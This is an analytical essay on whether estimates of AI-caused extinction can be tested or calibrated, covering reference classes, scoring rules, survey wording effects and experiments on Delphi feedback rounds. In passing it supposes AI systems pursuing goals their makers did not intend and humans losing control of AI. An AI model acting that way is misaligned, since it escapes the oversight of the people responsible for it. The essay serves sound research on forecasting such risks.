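Organisers can test forecasters on elections, ice sheets or payment outages because the outcomes become known. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think we can learn almost nothing about human extinction caused by AI from such tests. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to try to convince a sceptic, which are counting similar past events, calculating from a theory, or pointing to a good forecasting record. They think all three fail for AI extinction, and that governments therefore shouldn't base policy on estimates of its probability.

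People who make this case argue that nobody has good enough evidence to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe, though that could change. They don't object in principle to giving one-off events a probability, and they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander's defense of the practice in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*.

### Counting similar events

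An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of a group of similar drivers, called the reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%, which is still accurate enough for selling insurance. For human extinction from AI, people have proposed as reference classes the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

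The choice of reference class matters far more when the event has never happened. Laplace's rule of succession gives an event that hasn't occurred in n trials a 1/(n + 2) chance of occurring in the next. If AI is the next transformative technology after twenty that didn't wipe us out, the rule gives a 1/22, or 4.5%, chance of extinction. If each of humanity's roughly 300,000 years is a trial instead, the chance of extinction between now and 2100 is about 0.025%. These estimates differ by a factor of about 180, and we can't determine from the historical record which class to use.

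The problem remains even if we call the number a personal degree of belief. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that people who think of probability this way still have to decide what kind of event they are judging.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that calibration is always relative to some set of cases, so forecasters can choose a set they care about and use a method that is calibrated on it. This works well for insurers, but the set we care about for AI catastrophe contains no outcomes yet, so forecasters can't calibrate a method on it.

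### Calculating from a theory

Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, although nobody has observed one. They have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these because they understand how impact frequency falls as energy rises. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide.

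Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Even *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which treats extinction as a serious possibility, acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating its probability. Forecasters have built models of when very advanced AI will arrive, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) lists models whose median dates range from 2052 to after the year 3000. A theory of catastrophe would also have to address whether people would keep control.

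Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend, a "speculative" risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They put the asteroid YR4 in the same category. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then all but ruled out an impact. Narayanan and Kapoor don't count nuclear war as speculative, because the uncertainty is about how future events will unfold.

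This distinction doesn't help much with calibration. The 2% estimate for YR4 was credible because astronomers can test their orbital calculations on other asteroids. A 10% estimate for nuclear war in the next decade isn't speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, but it is nearly as hard to check as an estimate for AI. The 2024 argument is stronger because it depends only on whether anyone has tested the method that produced the number.

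### Learning from outcomes

In the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The table shows how the two forecasts would score under one outcome.

| Outcome | Brier score for 3% | Brier score for 0.38% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extinction | 0.0009 | 0.00001 | 0.0009 in favour of 0.38% |
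| Extinction | 0.9409 | 0.9924 | 0.0515 in favour of 3% |
| Expected score if 3% is right | 0.0291 | 0.0298 | 0.0007 in favour of 3% |

If either 3% or 0.38% is exactly right, the expected difference between the two forecasts' Brier scores is (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007. Even if 3% is right, the 0.38% forecast has a 97% chance of getting the better score. Someone who thought the two figures equally likely to be right, and then saw humanity reach 2100, should raise the probability that 0.38% was right from 50% to only 50.7%. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Harford (2026) remarks in *The problem with P(doom)* that "set a deadline and wait" is not a satisfactory way to test such a forecast.

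About thirty cases could distinguish a 10% risk from a 1% risk, but testing smaller estimates would take far more. Ruling out a 3% risk at the usual 5% significance level would require 99 comparable, independent worlds without a catastrophe, because 0.97ⁿ first falls below 5% at n = 99. Ruling out a 0.38% risk would require 787.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point with two imaginary forecasters. Both know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a figure below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the first would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. The first would need about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

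These figures overstate the difficulty, because the two forecasters answer different questions and either could be lucky in the questions they get. If both answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true chance below 1%. An insurer with plenty of claims data could therefore catch this bias, but a panel on AI catastrophe couldn't, because none of its questions about catastrophe has resolved.

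Scoring may also push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the best report is strictly the mean of the range. The mean can also be high. Someone who finds 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible should report 2.8%, which is above three of the four.

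They also suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its risks or take up forecasting. In Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers, those who had thought a lot about the question gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or a similar disaster, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. This fits the suspicion, but perhaps thinking about the risk gives people good reasons to worry.

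The sceptics are less consistent about whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if we take any of these numbers seriously, we should prefer the superforecasters', because past research found that forecasting experts do better than domain experts. But that research covered other kinds of questions, and they also argue that a record on other questions is no evidence of skill at forecasting AI catastrophe.

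### How the wording changes the answer

If experts had stable estimates, the phrasing of the question shouldn't affect their answers much. Grace and colleagues tested this in October 2023 by randomly assigning different versions of similar questions to 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

| Subject | Version | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| When machines will beat humans at every task | "In how many years will the chance be 50%?" | 17 years |
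| | "What is the chance within 10, 20 or 40 years?" | 34 years to reach 50% |
| When machines will be able to do all human work | Every task | 50% by 2047 |
| | All occupations | 50% by 2116 |
| Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Caused by advances in AI | Median 5% |
| | Caused by humans failing to control AI | Median 10% |
| | Caused by advances in AI within 100 years | Median 5% |

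The first pair is the clearest evidence, because both versions concern the same event and one answer is twice the other. The 69-year gap between tasks and occupations is larger but harder to interpret, because only the tasks version included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the occupations version began with questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

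The answers about extinction were steadier, but the median probability of extinction through losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI in general. The first is one way the second could happen, so it can't be more likely. The medians exaggerate the problem, though. About 51% of people gave at least a 10% probability in the version about control and 47% in the general one, a difference that could be due to chance. Grace and colleagues themselves count the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of even the average answers.

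In one study, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly a million times lower when the question included example odds of unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less suggestible, but the survey they answered included no such examples.

Feedback rounds can't correct for the effect of question wording, because everyone on a panel normally sees the same wording. Two panels given different wordings could each converge and still publish different figures. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the XPT's published medians may now anchor forecasters in later tournaments, so the range of their answers could narrow without new evidence.

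Forecasters can agree closely on this question, as language models already do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the general version of the extinction question. The researchers' answers in the survey had ranged from 0% to 100%, but the middle 90% of the models' estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from much the same text and probably share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right.

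### Replies about usefulness

The most common reply is that nobody can avoid these probabilities, because every decision implies one. Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on a safeguard that would halve the chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The spending is worthwhile if

p × 0.5 × $10 trillion > $10 billion,

which means that p, the chance of catastrophe without the safeguard, must be above 0.2%. A government that judges only by expected cost and turns the safeguard down is acting as if p were lower than that, whether or not it ever names a figure.

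In this example, the government should buy the safeguard whether it accepts the 3% or the 0.38% estimate, because both are above the 0.2% threshold. If the safeguard cost $100 billion, the threshold would be 2%, and the decision would depend on which forecaster's estimate the government accepted.

This is a good reason to think about probabilities, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate calibrated. Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that the other numbers in the calculation are just as uncertain, since we may not know whether a policy would halve the risk or increase it. They prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. In a 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan add that governments need a stronger justification to restrict an activity when the harms haven't happened yet.

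That last argument concerns what governments owe to the people they restrict, and better calibration would only partly answer it. But the sceptics also make a forecast without a reference class when they say, in their 2024 essay, that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader commented that uncertainty "cuts both ways", and that policies should also work if the risk is high.

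Defenders also say that uncalibrated estimates can still rank risks. If a panel overstates every risk threefold, the largest will still come first. But this works only if the errors are similar across risks. A panel that overstates vivid dangers threefold and estimates dull ones correctly could easily put them in the wrong order. Ranking depends on discrimination, the ability to tell larger risks from smaller ones, and for catastrophes we can't check discrimination or calibration.

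Estimates are more clearly useful for finding out why people disagree. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 3% and another at 0.38%. The first sees a 20% chance that an AI-assisted attack will shut down a national power grid by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 5% if it happened. The second sees a 2% chance of such an attack, but would go up to 4% if it happened. They would nearly agree after an attack, so much of their dispute is about whether one will happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that researchers can ask which assumptions matter, and which safeguards work under different assumptions, without a precise probability of extinction.

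### Replies about calibration

Some defenders avoid the charge of miscalibration by making a weaker claim about what the estimates mean. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains that risk scientists often treat a probability as the assessor's belief, given what they know. Saeri and colleagues describe their panel's percentages the same way. This is honest, but readers still want to know whether people with such beliefs tend to be right.

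Publishing a range is honest in the same way. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but prefers to show the whole distribution because the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Readers can then see how weakly supported the 1.6% is. However, the outcome can't be used to test the range. One forecaster might be sure that the chance is 2%, while another thinks it equally likely to be 0.1% or 3.9%. Both have to give 2% as their single probability, so they get the same score whatever happens.

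To answer this objection, defenders would need evidence that forecasters who are accurate on questions that resolve are also accurate about catastrophe, or a substitute for the missing outcome that tracks the truth. On the first, Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster who has correctly predicted when AI would reach various milestones deserves more trust about later milestones, but they don't extend this to extinction.

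Even a good record of forecasting AI milestones may reveal little about how well someone estimates the risk of catastrophe. In 2025 the two sceptics wrote a joint statement with people who expect AI to transform the world within a decade, including Daniel Kokotajlo. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two sides expect similar things in the near term and disagree mainly about what happens if much stronger AI arrives. Where their near-term forecasts match, scoring them can't show whose estimate of catastrophe to believe.

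## What experiments show about revision between rounds

Nobody can score a panel's estimate of AI catastrophe, but researchers have tested feedback rounds for more than fifty years on questions with known answers. In most of the experiments, people estimate a number, see some information about other people's estimates, and answer again. The results show whether people who revise move towards the truth or only towards the median.

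Feedback is useful only if the group's later answer is closer to the truth than its first-round average. The later answer must also be closer than the one the same people would give if asked again without feedback, because a second look might help by itself. Many studies instead report how close individual panellists came to the truth. That test is much easier to pass, because individual errors can shrink, as they did on the payments panel, without any change in the group's answer.

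### RAND's almanac questions

Dalkey reported the largest of the early tests in 1969. In it, 14 groups of 11 to 30 students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, answered questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough to make an informed guess. Between rounds they normally saw their group's median and quartiles.

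The group's median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved away on 51 and stayed the same on 80. Chance would produce such a lopsided result less than 1% of the time, and no group in this comparison got worse on more questions than it improved on. The improvements were small, though, and Dalkey thought they were much smaller than the reduction in spread. When a group's first median was already very accurate, feedback on average made it worse.

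To find out whether feedback or rethinking was responsible, Dalkey had two groups answer a second time without feedback, one after a day and the other after half an hour. Both then saw the usual statistics and answered a third time. Another group had feedback from the start. Each group answered 20 questions.

| Group | Before answering again | Median better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A day's wait, no feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
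| A | Feedback | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| B | Feedback | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| B | More feedback | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| C | Half an hour's wait, no feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| C | Feedback | 9 | 6 | 5 |

Rethinking without feedback produced 13 improvements and 16 losses. The first feedback produced 23 improvements and 16 losses across the three groups, which is better but could easily be due to chance. Dalkey wrote that the groups that gained nothing from rethinking showed "definite improvement with feedback". That is true of group C, but group A had as many losses as improvements.

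### What the reviews add

Rowe and Wright's 1999 tally, which favours Delphi over averages of independent answers by 12 to 2, is hard to attribute to chance. If Delphi made no difference, it would win at least 12 of 14 decided comparisons less than 1% of the time. Delphi also beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. But a tally doesn't measure the size of each win, so a long run of tiny improvements would produce the same result. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published alongside the review, says that there are too few validation studies and that these often leave out the conditions of the experiment.

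In *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996), Rowe and Wright had people forecast economic and political events. They compared procedures with different kinds of feedback and one with none. Accuracy rose in all of them, even without feedback.

This differs from Dalkey's result, perhaps because people have more to reconsider when forecasting a political event than when guessing the number of telephones in Africa. When a study of forecasts compares only the first and second rounds, a gain that seems to come from feedback may have come from thinking again. Panels on AI risk usually publish only this comparison, if they publish their first-round answers at all.

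In *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts* (2011), Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues also asked whether the process "simply induces consensus". They modelled what led people forecasting Australian rules football to change their minds. In their 2023 work on virtuous opinion change, Bolger and colleagues extended this approach to an experiment in which people made a forecast, saw other opinions and could then revise it. They varied how many opinions people saw and how much these differed.

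People were more likely to change their forecasts after seeing few or many opinions than after seeing a middling number. But the number of opinions they saw had no effect on how much their changes improved accuracy. An organiser who gets more panellists to revise therefore can't assume that the estimates are getting better.

### Zurich and Philadelphia

Two experiments with similar questions seem to contradict each other. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) had 144 students in Zurich answer six questions about Swiss geography and crime. The students sat in groups of 12 and answered each question five times, earning money for every answer close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's mean for two questions, everyone's answers for another two, and nothing for the other two.

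Feedback greatly reduced the spread of the answers but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's average. Without feedback, neither changed much.

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) came to the opposite conclusion in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*. They gave 16 questions to undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania, with more than 90 in each of three conditions. Some students answered twice on their own. Others saw the first answers of a group of eight to ten, discussed them in an online chat for 90 seconds, and answered again in private.

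Students who worked alone did not improve significantly on any of the 16 questions, while those who had chatted improved on 12. For example, the typical error on the height of the world's tallest building fell from 1,723 feet to 1,148 in one of the two chat conditions, but only from 1,770 to 1,673 among students working alone. Gürçay and colleagues also applied their own tests to the Zurich data and found that feedback had helped there too.

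Most of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Lorenz and colleagues looked mainly at the error of the group's average. In their main tests, Gürçay and colleagues compared the errors of individual students, which can shrink just because the students' estimates converge.

The model that Gürçay and colleagues fitted to their data makes this plain. In a group of n people, someone who thinks that c of the others will do worse than she does is supposed to revise to

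(c/n) × her first estimate + (1 − c/n) × the group's first median.

The payments panellist said 40% when the median was 8%. If she thinks that two of the other four will do worse than her, then under the model she revises to 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 8, or about 21%.

Everyone in this model moves towards the median without crossing it, so the group's median stays where it was, apart from small shifts in groups with an even number of members. Yet Gürçay and colleagues found that individual errors were significantly smaller in the model's second-round estimates than in the real first-round ones on 15 of the 16 questions. This test therefore can't show that feedback improves the group's answer, because individual errors can shrink while the median barely moves.

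Lorenz and colleagues' result is also weaker than their title implies. They had only 24 group answers to compare for each kind of feedback (12 groups answering two questions each), so their experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. They report a slight fall in the group's error, especially where students saw the mean.

Even that slight fall may be partly a coincidence. The students' guesses were lopsided, with most too low and a few enormously too high. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged each group by its geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses, so that a guess ten times too high offsets one ten times too low. On all six questions, the ordinary mean of all the first guesses was too high and the geometric mean was too low. For the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, which was 198, the ordinary mean was 838 and the geometric mean was 174. Students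 who moved towards the inflated mean they had been shown therefore pushed the geometric mean in the right direction.

Other experiments suggest the same difference between individuals and groups. In *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (2020), people saw either several other estimates or their geometric mean. Both kinds of feedback made individuals much more accurate but the group only slightly more accurate. *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups* (2017) reports that feedback also improved group accuracy in France and Japan, but notes that whether it does so depends on how one defines group performance. These results suggest that feedback usually improves a group's central estimate a little, and that published gains in individual accuracy greatly exaggerate that benefit.

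### Who influences whom

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) varied whose answers people saw when online groups estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal. They randomly assigned people to one of three arrangements. In decentralised networks, everybody had the same number of contacts. In centralised networks, some people's answers reached far more of the group than others'. People in the control group saw nobody else's answers.

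Feedback made the group's average more accurate in the decentralised networks and less accurate in the centralised ones. The decentralised groups improved because people whose first answers were better tended to revise less, so the average moved towards them, as in Dalkey's account of holdouts and swingers. In a centralised network, the average moves towards whoever is at the centre. On the payments panel, that would help if the tester were at the centre and hurt if the panellist who said 2% were there.

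Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds, but centralisation doesn't explain why the Zurich groups failed to improve. Those groups were decentralised, since everyone saw the same mean or the same twelve answers and nobody had a privileged position.

The remaining explanation is the distribution of first estimates. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that the effect of influence depends on the network and this distribution together, so neither predicts it alone.

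In the Zurich data, the ordinary mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first answer in only about 21% of cases, so a group that followed one random member would usually have done better than a group that moved to its mean. On the logarithmic scale, the average beat the individual in 77% of cases, so following one person would usually have been worse. Feedback can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the figure people see is a good summary of what the group knows. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which used a mathematical model to reproduce the results of an earlier experiment, calls the general question of whether influence is good or bad "ill-defined".

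When a panel on AI catastrophe has a few estimates far above the rest, its organisers will find it hard to decide whether to show the mean or the median between rounds. The choice depends on whether the high estimates are blunders, like most of the enormous guesses in Zurich, or come from the people who understand the problem best. Organisers who already knew that would have little need for a second round.

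An ordinary Delphi panel is decentralised because all its members see the same summary. It can become centralised unintentionally, for instance if one panellist writes three persuasive pages and the others write a line each. Anonymity hides the writer's reputation but doesn't limit how many people read those pages. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (2020) cites a theoretical result that a growing group keeps the benefits of averaging only if its most influential member's share of influence shrinks towards zero. Adding panellists therefore doesn't help if they all defer to the same person.

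### When the majority is wrong

People who are wrong usually change their answers more often than people who are right. This makes the average answer more accurate, but it doesn't always improve the result of a vote. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) reports an experiment with questions that had two possible answers. After seeing how others had answered, 21% of those who were wrong changed their answer, compared with 13% of those who were right.

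In all 27 groups that began with a correct majority and then changed, the majority grew. But of the 21 that began with a wrong majority and then changed, 17 became more wrong.

These seemingly contradictory findings are compatible because people mostly change their answers when the majority disagrees with them. The table shows two invented groups of 20.

| Majority at the start | Correct at first | Correct people who switched | Wrong people who switched | Correct at the end |
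|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 14 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Across both groups, 20% of the people who were wrong switched answers, compared with 15% of those who were right, and the total number of correct answers rose from 20 to 21. But the group with the wrong majority ended up with one fewer correct answer. A researcher who looked only at the totals would recommend feedback, even though it hurt the group that most needed help.

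Panellists on AI risk state probabilities instead of voting, so these percentages don't carry over directly. But something similar happened with numerical estimates in Philadelphia. On most questions, the students who started closest to the truth changed their estimates less than the others in their group. They changed them more on the questions about how many Americans have a pet and how many paid no income tax. The chat didn't improve accuracy on those two questions, and the typical answer stayed more than 20 percentage points from the truth. Most of the group shared an error, so anyone near the truth was far from the median and had a strong reason to doubt their own answer.

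Distance from the median explains much of this. The French and Japanese experiments also found that people gave more weight to the group's estimate the further it was from their own. This moves outlying estimates closer to the truth when the group is roughly right, but when the group shares a mistake, it most strongly affects the people who avoided it.

Girard and colleagues chose some questions because people tend to answer them confidently but wrongly. One was a well-known logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. They had 52 students answer five questions ten times each, and between rounds showed them the answers of some or all of the others. The students earned ten tokens for a correct answer, none for a wrong one and six for admitting that they weren't sure.

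About 90% of the students who began with the correct answer kept it in later rounds. Those who admitted they were unsure learned the most, and about half of them were right by the end. Only about a quarter of those who began with a wrong answer ended with the right one. It therefore seems sensible to let panellists say that they don't know. Requiring a number from everyone gives people who are ready to learn a position to defend, and it includes their guesses in the median that everyone else sees.

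### Error, ranges and confidence

None of these experiments directly shows whether feedback improves calibration. In most of them, participants gave a single best guess at a quantity or chose between answers, and researchers measured how wrong they were. To test calibration, researchers would need to collect probabilities or ranges before and after feedback. A panel's best guess can get slightly better while its range gets much worse, and the experiments give some reason to expect this.

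As the answers drew together, the truth tended to end up near the edge of the group's range instead of the middle. Lorenz and colleagues call this the "range reduction effect". A government that treated the final spread of answers as the range of plausible values would have been misled more than if it had used the first-round spread.

Dalkey found the same thing in his own data. Before feedback, a group's average error rose in proportion to the spread of its answers, so a wide spread was a useful warning. Combining the spread with the students' ratings of how well they knew the subject gave a better one. The median was typically within about 15% of the truth when the spread was small and the ratings were high, but typically off by a factor of three when the spread was very wide and the ratings were middling. After feedback, the error was larger relative to the spread, and he concluded that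 "too much convergence" had taken place.

Even the first-round spread was too narrow. In two experiments, Dalkey asked students for quartiles instead of a single number. Quartiles are a low, a middle and a high figure that divide the possibilities into four equally likely parts. He combined each group's answers into one distribution, which was on average three times as wide as the spread of single guesses. When he tripled the spread of the single guesses, nearly all of the apparent bias disappeared, because the errors were then about as large as expected from sampling alone.

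The students who gave quartiles also seemed to benefit more from feedback. In one group of 30, the median improved on ten questions and got worse on only one. The other group was compared with a group that gave single numbers, and the difference wasn't significant. This evidence is weak, but it agrees with the results from Cooke's panels, where asking experts for ranges accounted for most of the gain in accuracy.

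The evidence on confidence is mixed. Lorenz and colleagues found that students felt surer of their answers after feedback, although the group's answer was no better. In Philadelphia, students paid for their own accuracy became more confident on half of the 16 questions, but those paid for the accuracy of the group's median did so on only two. So feedback doesn't inevitably make panellists overconfident. An outside reader may still become overconfident after seeing a narrow spread, because they can't tell how sure the panellists feel.

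### Students, experts and the number of rounds

One fair objection is that students guessing at Swiss crime figures have little in common with AI researchers estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Rowe and Wright similarly argue that laboratory studies seldom control how expert the panellists are or what feedback they get, and that a Delphi run to its original specification might do better than those studied.

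A few tests come closer to real forecasting. Dalkey describes a study by Campbell in which graduate students, some with business experience, made short-term forecasts of 16 economic indicators. Compared with groups using whatever methods they liked, Delphi groups did better on 13 indicators and worse on two. But this is an easier standard than a first-round average. *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* studied established work groups forecasting sales. Every group method it tried beat the average of the members' earlier forecasts. The two largest improvements came from the first round of Delphi and from selecting the member judged to have the most accurate earlier forecasts.

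The trials that use real experts tend not to measure accuracy. Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, compared two kinds of feedback in a working Delphi panel. They measured how many experts dropped out, how far opinions changed and how much agreement rose. In a later trial, *The effects of feeding back experts' own initial ratings in Delphi studies* (2018), they reminded a randomly chosen group of experts of their own first ratings, and again measured changes in opinion and agreement. Ratings of this sort often have no correct answer, so the researchers could hardly have measured accuracy. As a result, the studies with the most realistic panellists don't show whether the experts' ratings became more accurate between rounds.

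More rounds probably wouldn't change the results much. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* describes a game in which groups of six estimated proportions three times. The median individual error, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 11.9 in the first round, 10.0 in the second and 9.8 in the third, so about nine-tenths of the improvement came with the first revision. The RAND experiment in which accuracy peaked in the second round fits this pattern. So does Dalkey's group B, which had 13 changes for better or worse after its first round of feedback and nine after its second.

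A harder problem for AI panels is that the benefit of feedback depends on better-informed people sticking to their estimates. This is reasonable to expect with almanac questions. Someone who once read how many telephones there were in Africa has reason to trust their number and won't change it much after seeing strangers' guesses. No one has comparable knowledge of how many AI catastrophes there will be by 2050. An expert who won't move from 1%, or from 50%, may know something important, but may also be reluctant to abandon a figure they have defended in public for ten years.

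### Which feedback to give

New facts are the most promising kind of feedback. In the 1970 experiment by Dalkey and colleagues, giving students a relevant fact improved their accuracy and led them to change more of their answers. Telling each student their own percentile in the group did not improve accuracy. Dalkey had hoped it would, because it removes the target that people drift towards.

Sharing reasons has had more mixed results. In Dalkey's test, students read one another's reasons, and in the next round the group's median improved on four questions and got worse on eight, though a difference of that size could be chance. Gürçay and colleagues cite later studies with better results. In 1974 Best found that a Delphi group given reasons and statistics was more accurate than one given only statistics. In 2005 Rowe, Wright and McColl found that either kind of feedback was better than none.

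Their own analysis of the Philadelphia chats suggests that it is hard to predict which conversations will help. Three raters sorted every line into types, such as offering information, questioning a claim or changing an estimate. Groups did better when members posted more estimates and were willing to change them, but all the types together explained only about 3% of the variation in accuracy.

Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, recommend asking panellists for detailed reasoning and sharing it with the panel, because it gives the best clue to which direction the truth lies in. They also point out that people generally give other people's views too little weight. If so, panellists can revise too much on one question and too little on another, and telling them to be more or less open-minded would fix one problem but worsen the other. Seeing each other's reasons gives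 them at least some basis for telling the two situations apart.

None of these forms of feedback protects a correct minority on its own. Wright and Rowe conclude in *Group-based judgmental forecasting* that people are most likely to change their opinions appropriately when the group is varied and the minority's view has some protection. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using people's reluctance to change their estimates as information. When a crowd shares a bias, feedback draws most people's estimates closer together around the wrong value, and the people who resist may know better.

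On the payments panel, this rule would pick out the tester if she held at 20% while the others drifted towards 8%, but it would just as readily pick out the panellist at 2% if he were the one who refused to move. When a question has no answer to check against, the organisers can't distinguish these cases using the estimates alone. They can ask whoever refuses to move what the others have missed, and check the reply. For example, if the reply is that most of the country's banks depend on one supplier, and the claim is true, the organisers can send it to everyone before the next round.

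## What happened between rounds in panels on AI risk

In laboratory experiments, feedback usually drew people's answers together and made the group's answer slightly more accurate. Panels on AI risk haven't consistently shown either effect. In two long debates between AI experts and superforecasters, participants read each other's arguments for weeks or months and hardly changed their estimates. In a 2026 panel on biological risk, the estimates converged, but only after the panellists learned the result of an experiment. The Delphi study of 272 experts reported only the final estimates of harm, so it is unclear whether many of the experts changed their minds or almost none did.

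### The Delphi study's three rounds

Saeri and colleagues ran their rounds in September, October and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them (79%) completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems' lack of transparency.

For each risk, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause in the five years to September 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody would add safeguards specific to AI, and once assuming that governments and companies would take cost-effective precautions. The published chance of catastrophe is the mean percentage that panellists gave to the catastrophic level. The table shows four of the risks with the highest expected severity.

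| Risk | Raters | Catastrophe, no new safeguards (95% interval) | Catastrophe, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

The intervals show roughly how much the mean might have differed if the organisers had drawn another sample of similar experts. They don't account for mistakes that such experts share.

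Between rounds, panellists saw histograms of the ratings, the other experts' comments, and a summary of those comments written by a language model. In the third round, for example, the feedback on AI systems that pursue their own goals included 12 comments. One expert expected that by 2030 AI systems would be able to complete engineering tasks lasting 40 to 80 hours, and so carry out sustained cyberattacks. Another thought any harm would come from human values built into the systems, because AI has no goals of its own. Bolger and Wright recommend this kind of feedback, which gives reasons as well as numbers. But the survey also filled in each panellist's earlier answers, which saved time and made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

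Saeri and colleagues report no estimates of harm from the first or second round. The interactive chart in MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* is labelled "Round 3 Data" and includes no earlier data. The team has put its data online, so others may be able to compare the rounds. Until someone does, readers can't tell whether two rounds of feedback, which took an extra two months, raised the estimates, lowered them or made no difference. Even a first-round average wouldn't show which figure was more accurate.

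The published comments show that at least some panellists revised their ratings. One changed their scores for competition between developers after reading the others' comments and deciding that cutting corners on safety could lead to quite severe harm. Another refused to change their rating for false information, while admitting that it "may not be consensus". The organisers chose which comments to publish, partly for clarity and variety, so we can't use them to estimate how many panellists changed their ratings.

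Saeri and colleagues' panel ended without agreement about catastrophe. Disagreement about severity was greatest in the tails, and experts differed sharply over how much probability to put on the worst outcomes. The researchers set no consensus threshold for these estimates.

### What the panellists counted as a catastrophe

Part of the remaining disagreement was about what the question meant. More than a million deaths counted as a catastrophe, and so did a financial loss of $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the harms at its thresholds may not be equally bad. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

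The financial threshold caused the most obvious trouble. A loss of $100 billion over five years averages $20 billion a year, and in comments on fraud and cyberattacks, panellists wrote that losses involving AI had already passed that annual figure. Someone who reads the scale this way should put the chance of catastrophe from fraud near 100%, because they think it is already happening. Someone who imagines a disaster that kills a million people might say 1%. If one panellist in ten gave 95% and the rest gave 1%, the mean would be 10.4%, which nobody on the panel believed, and the median would be 1%.

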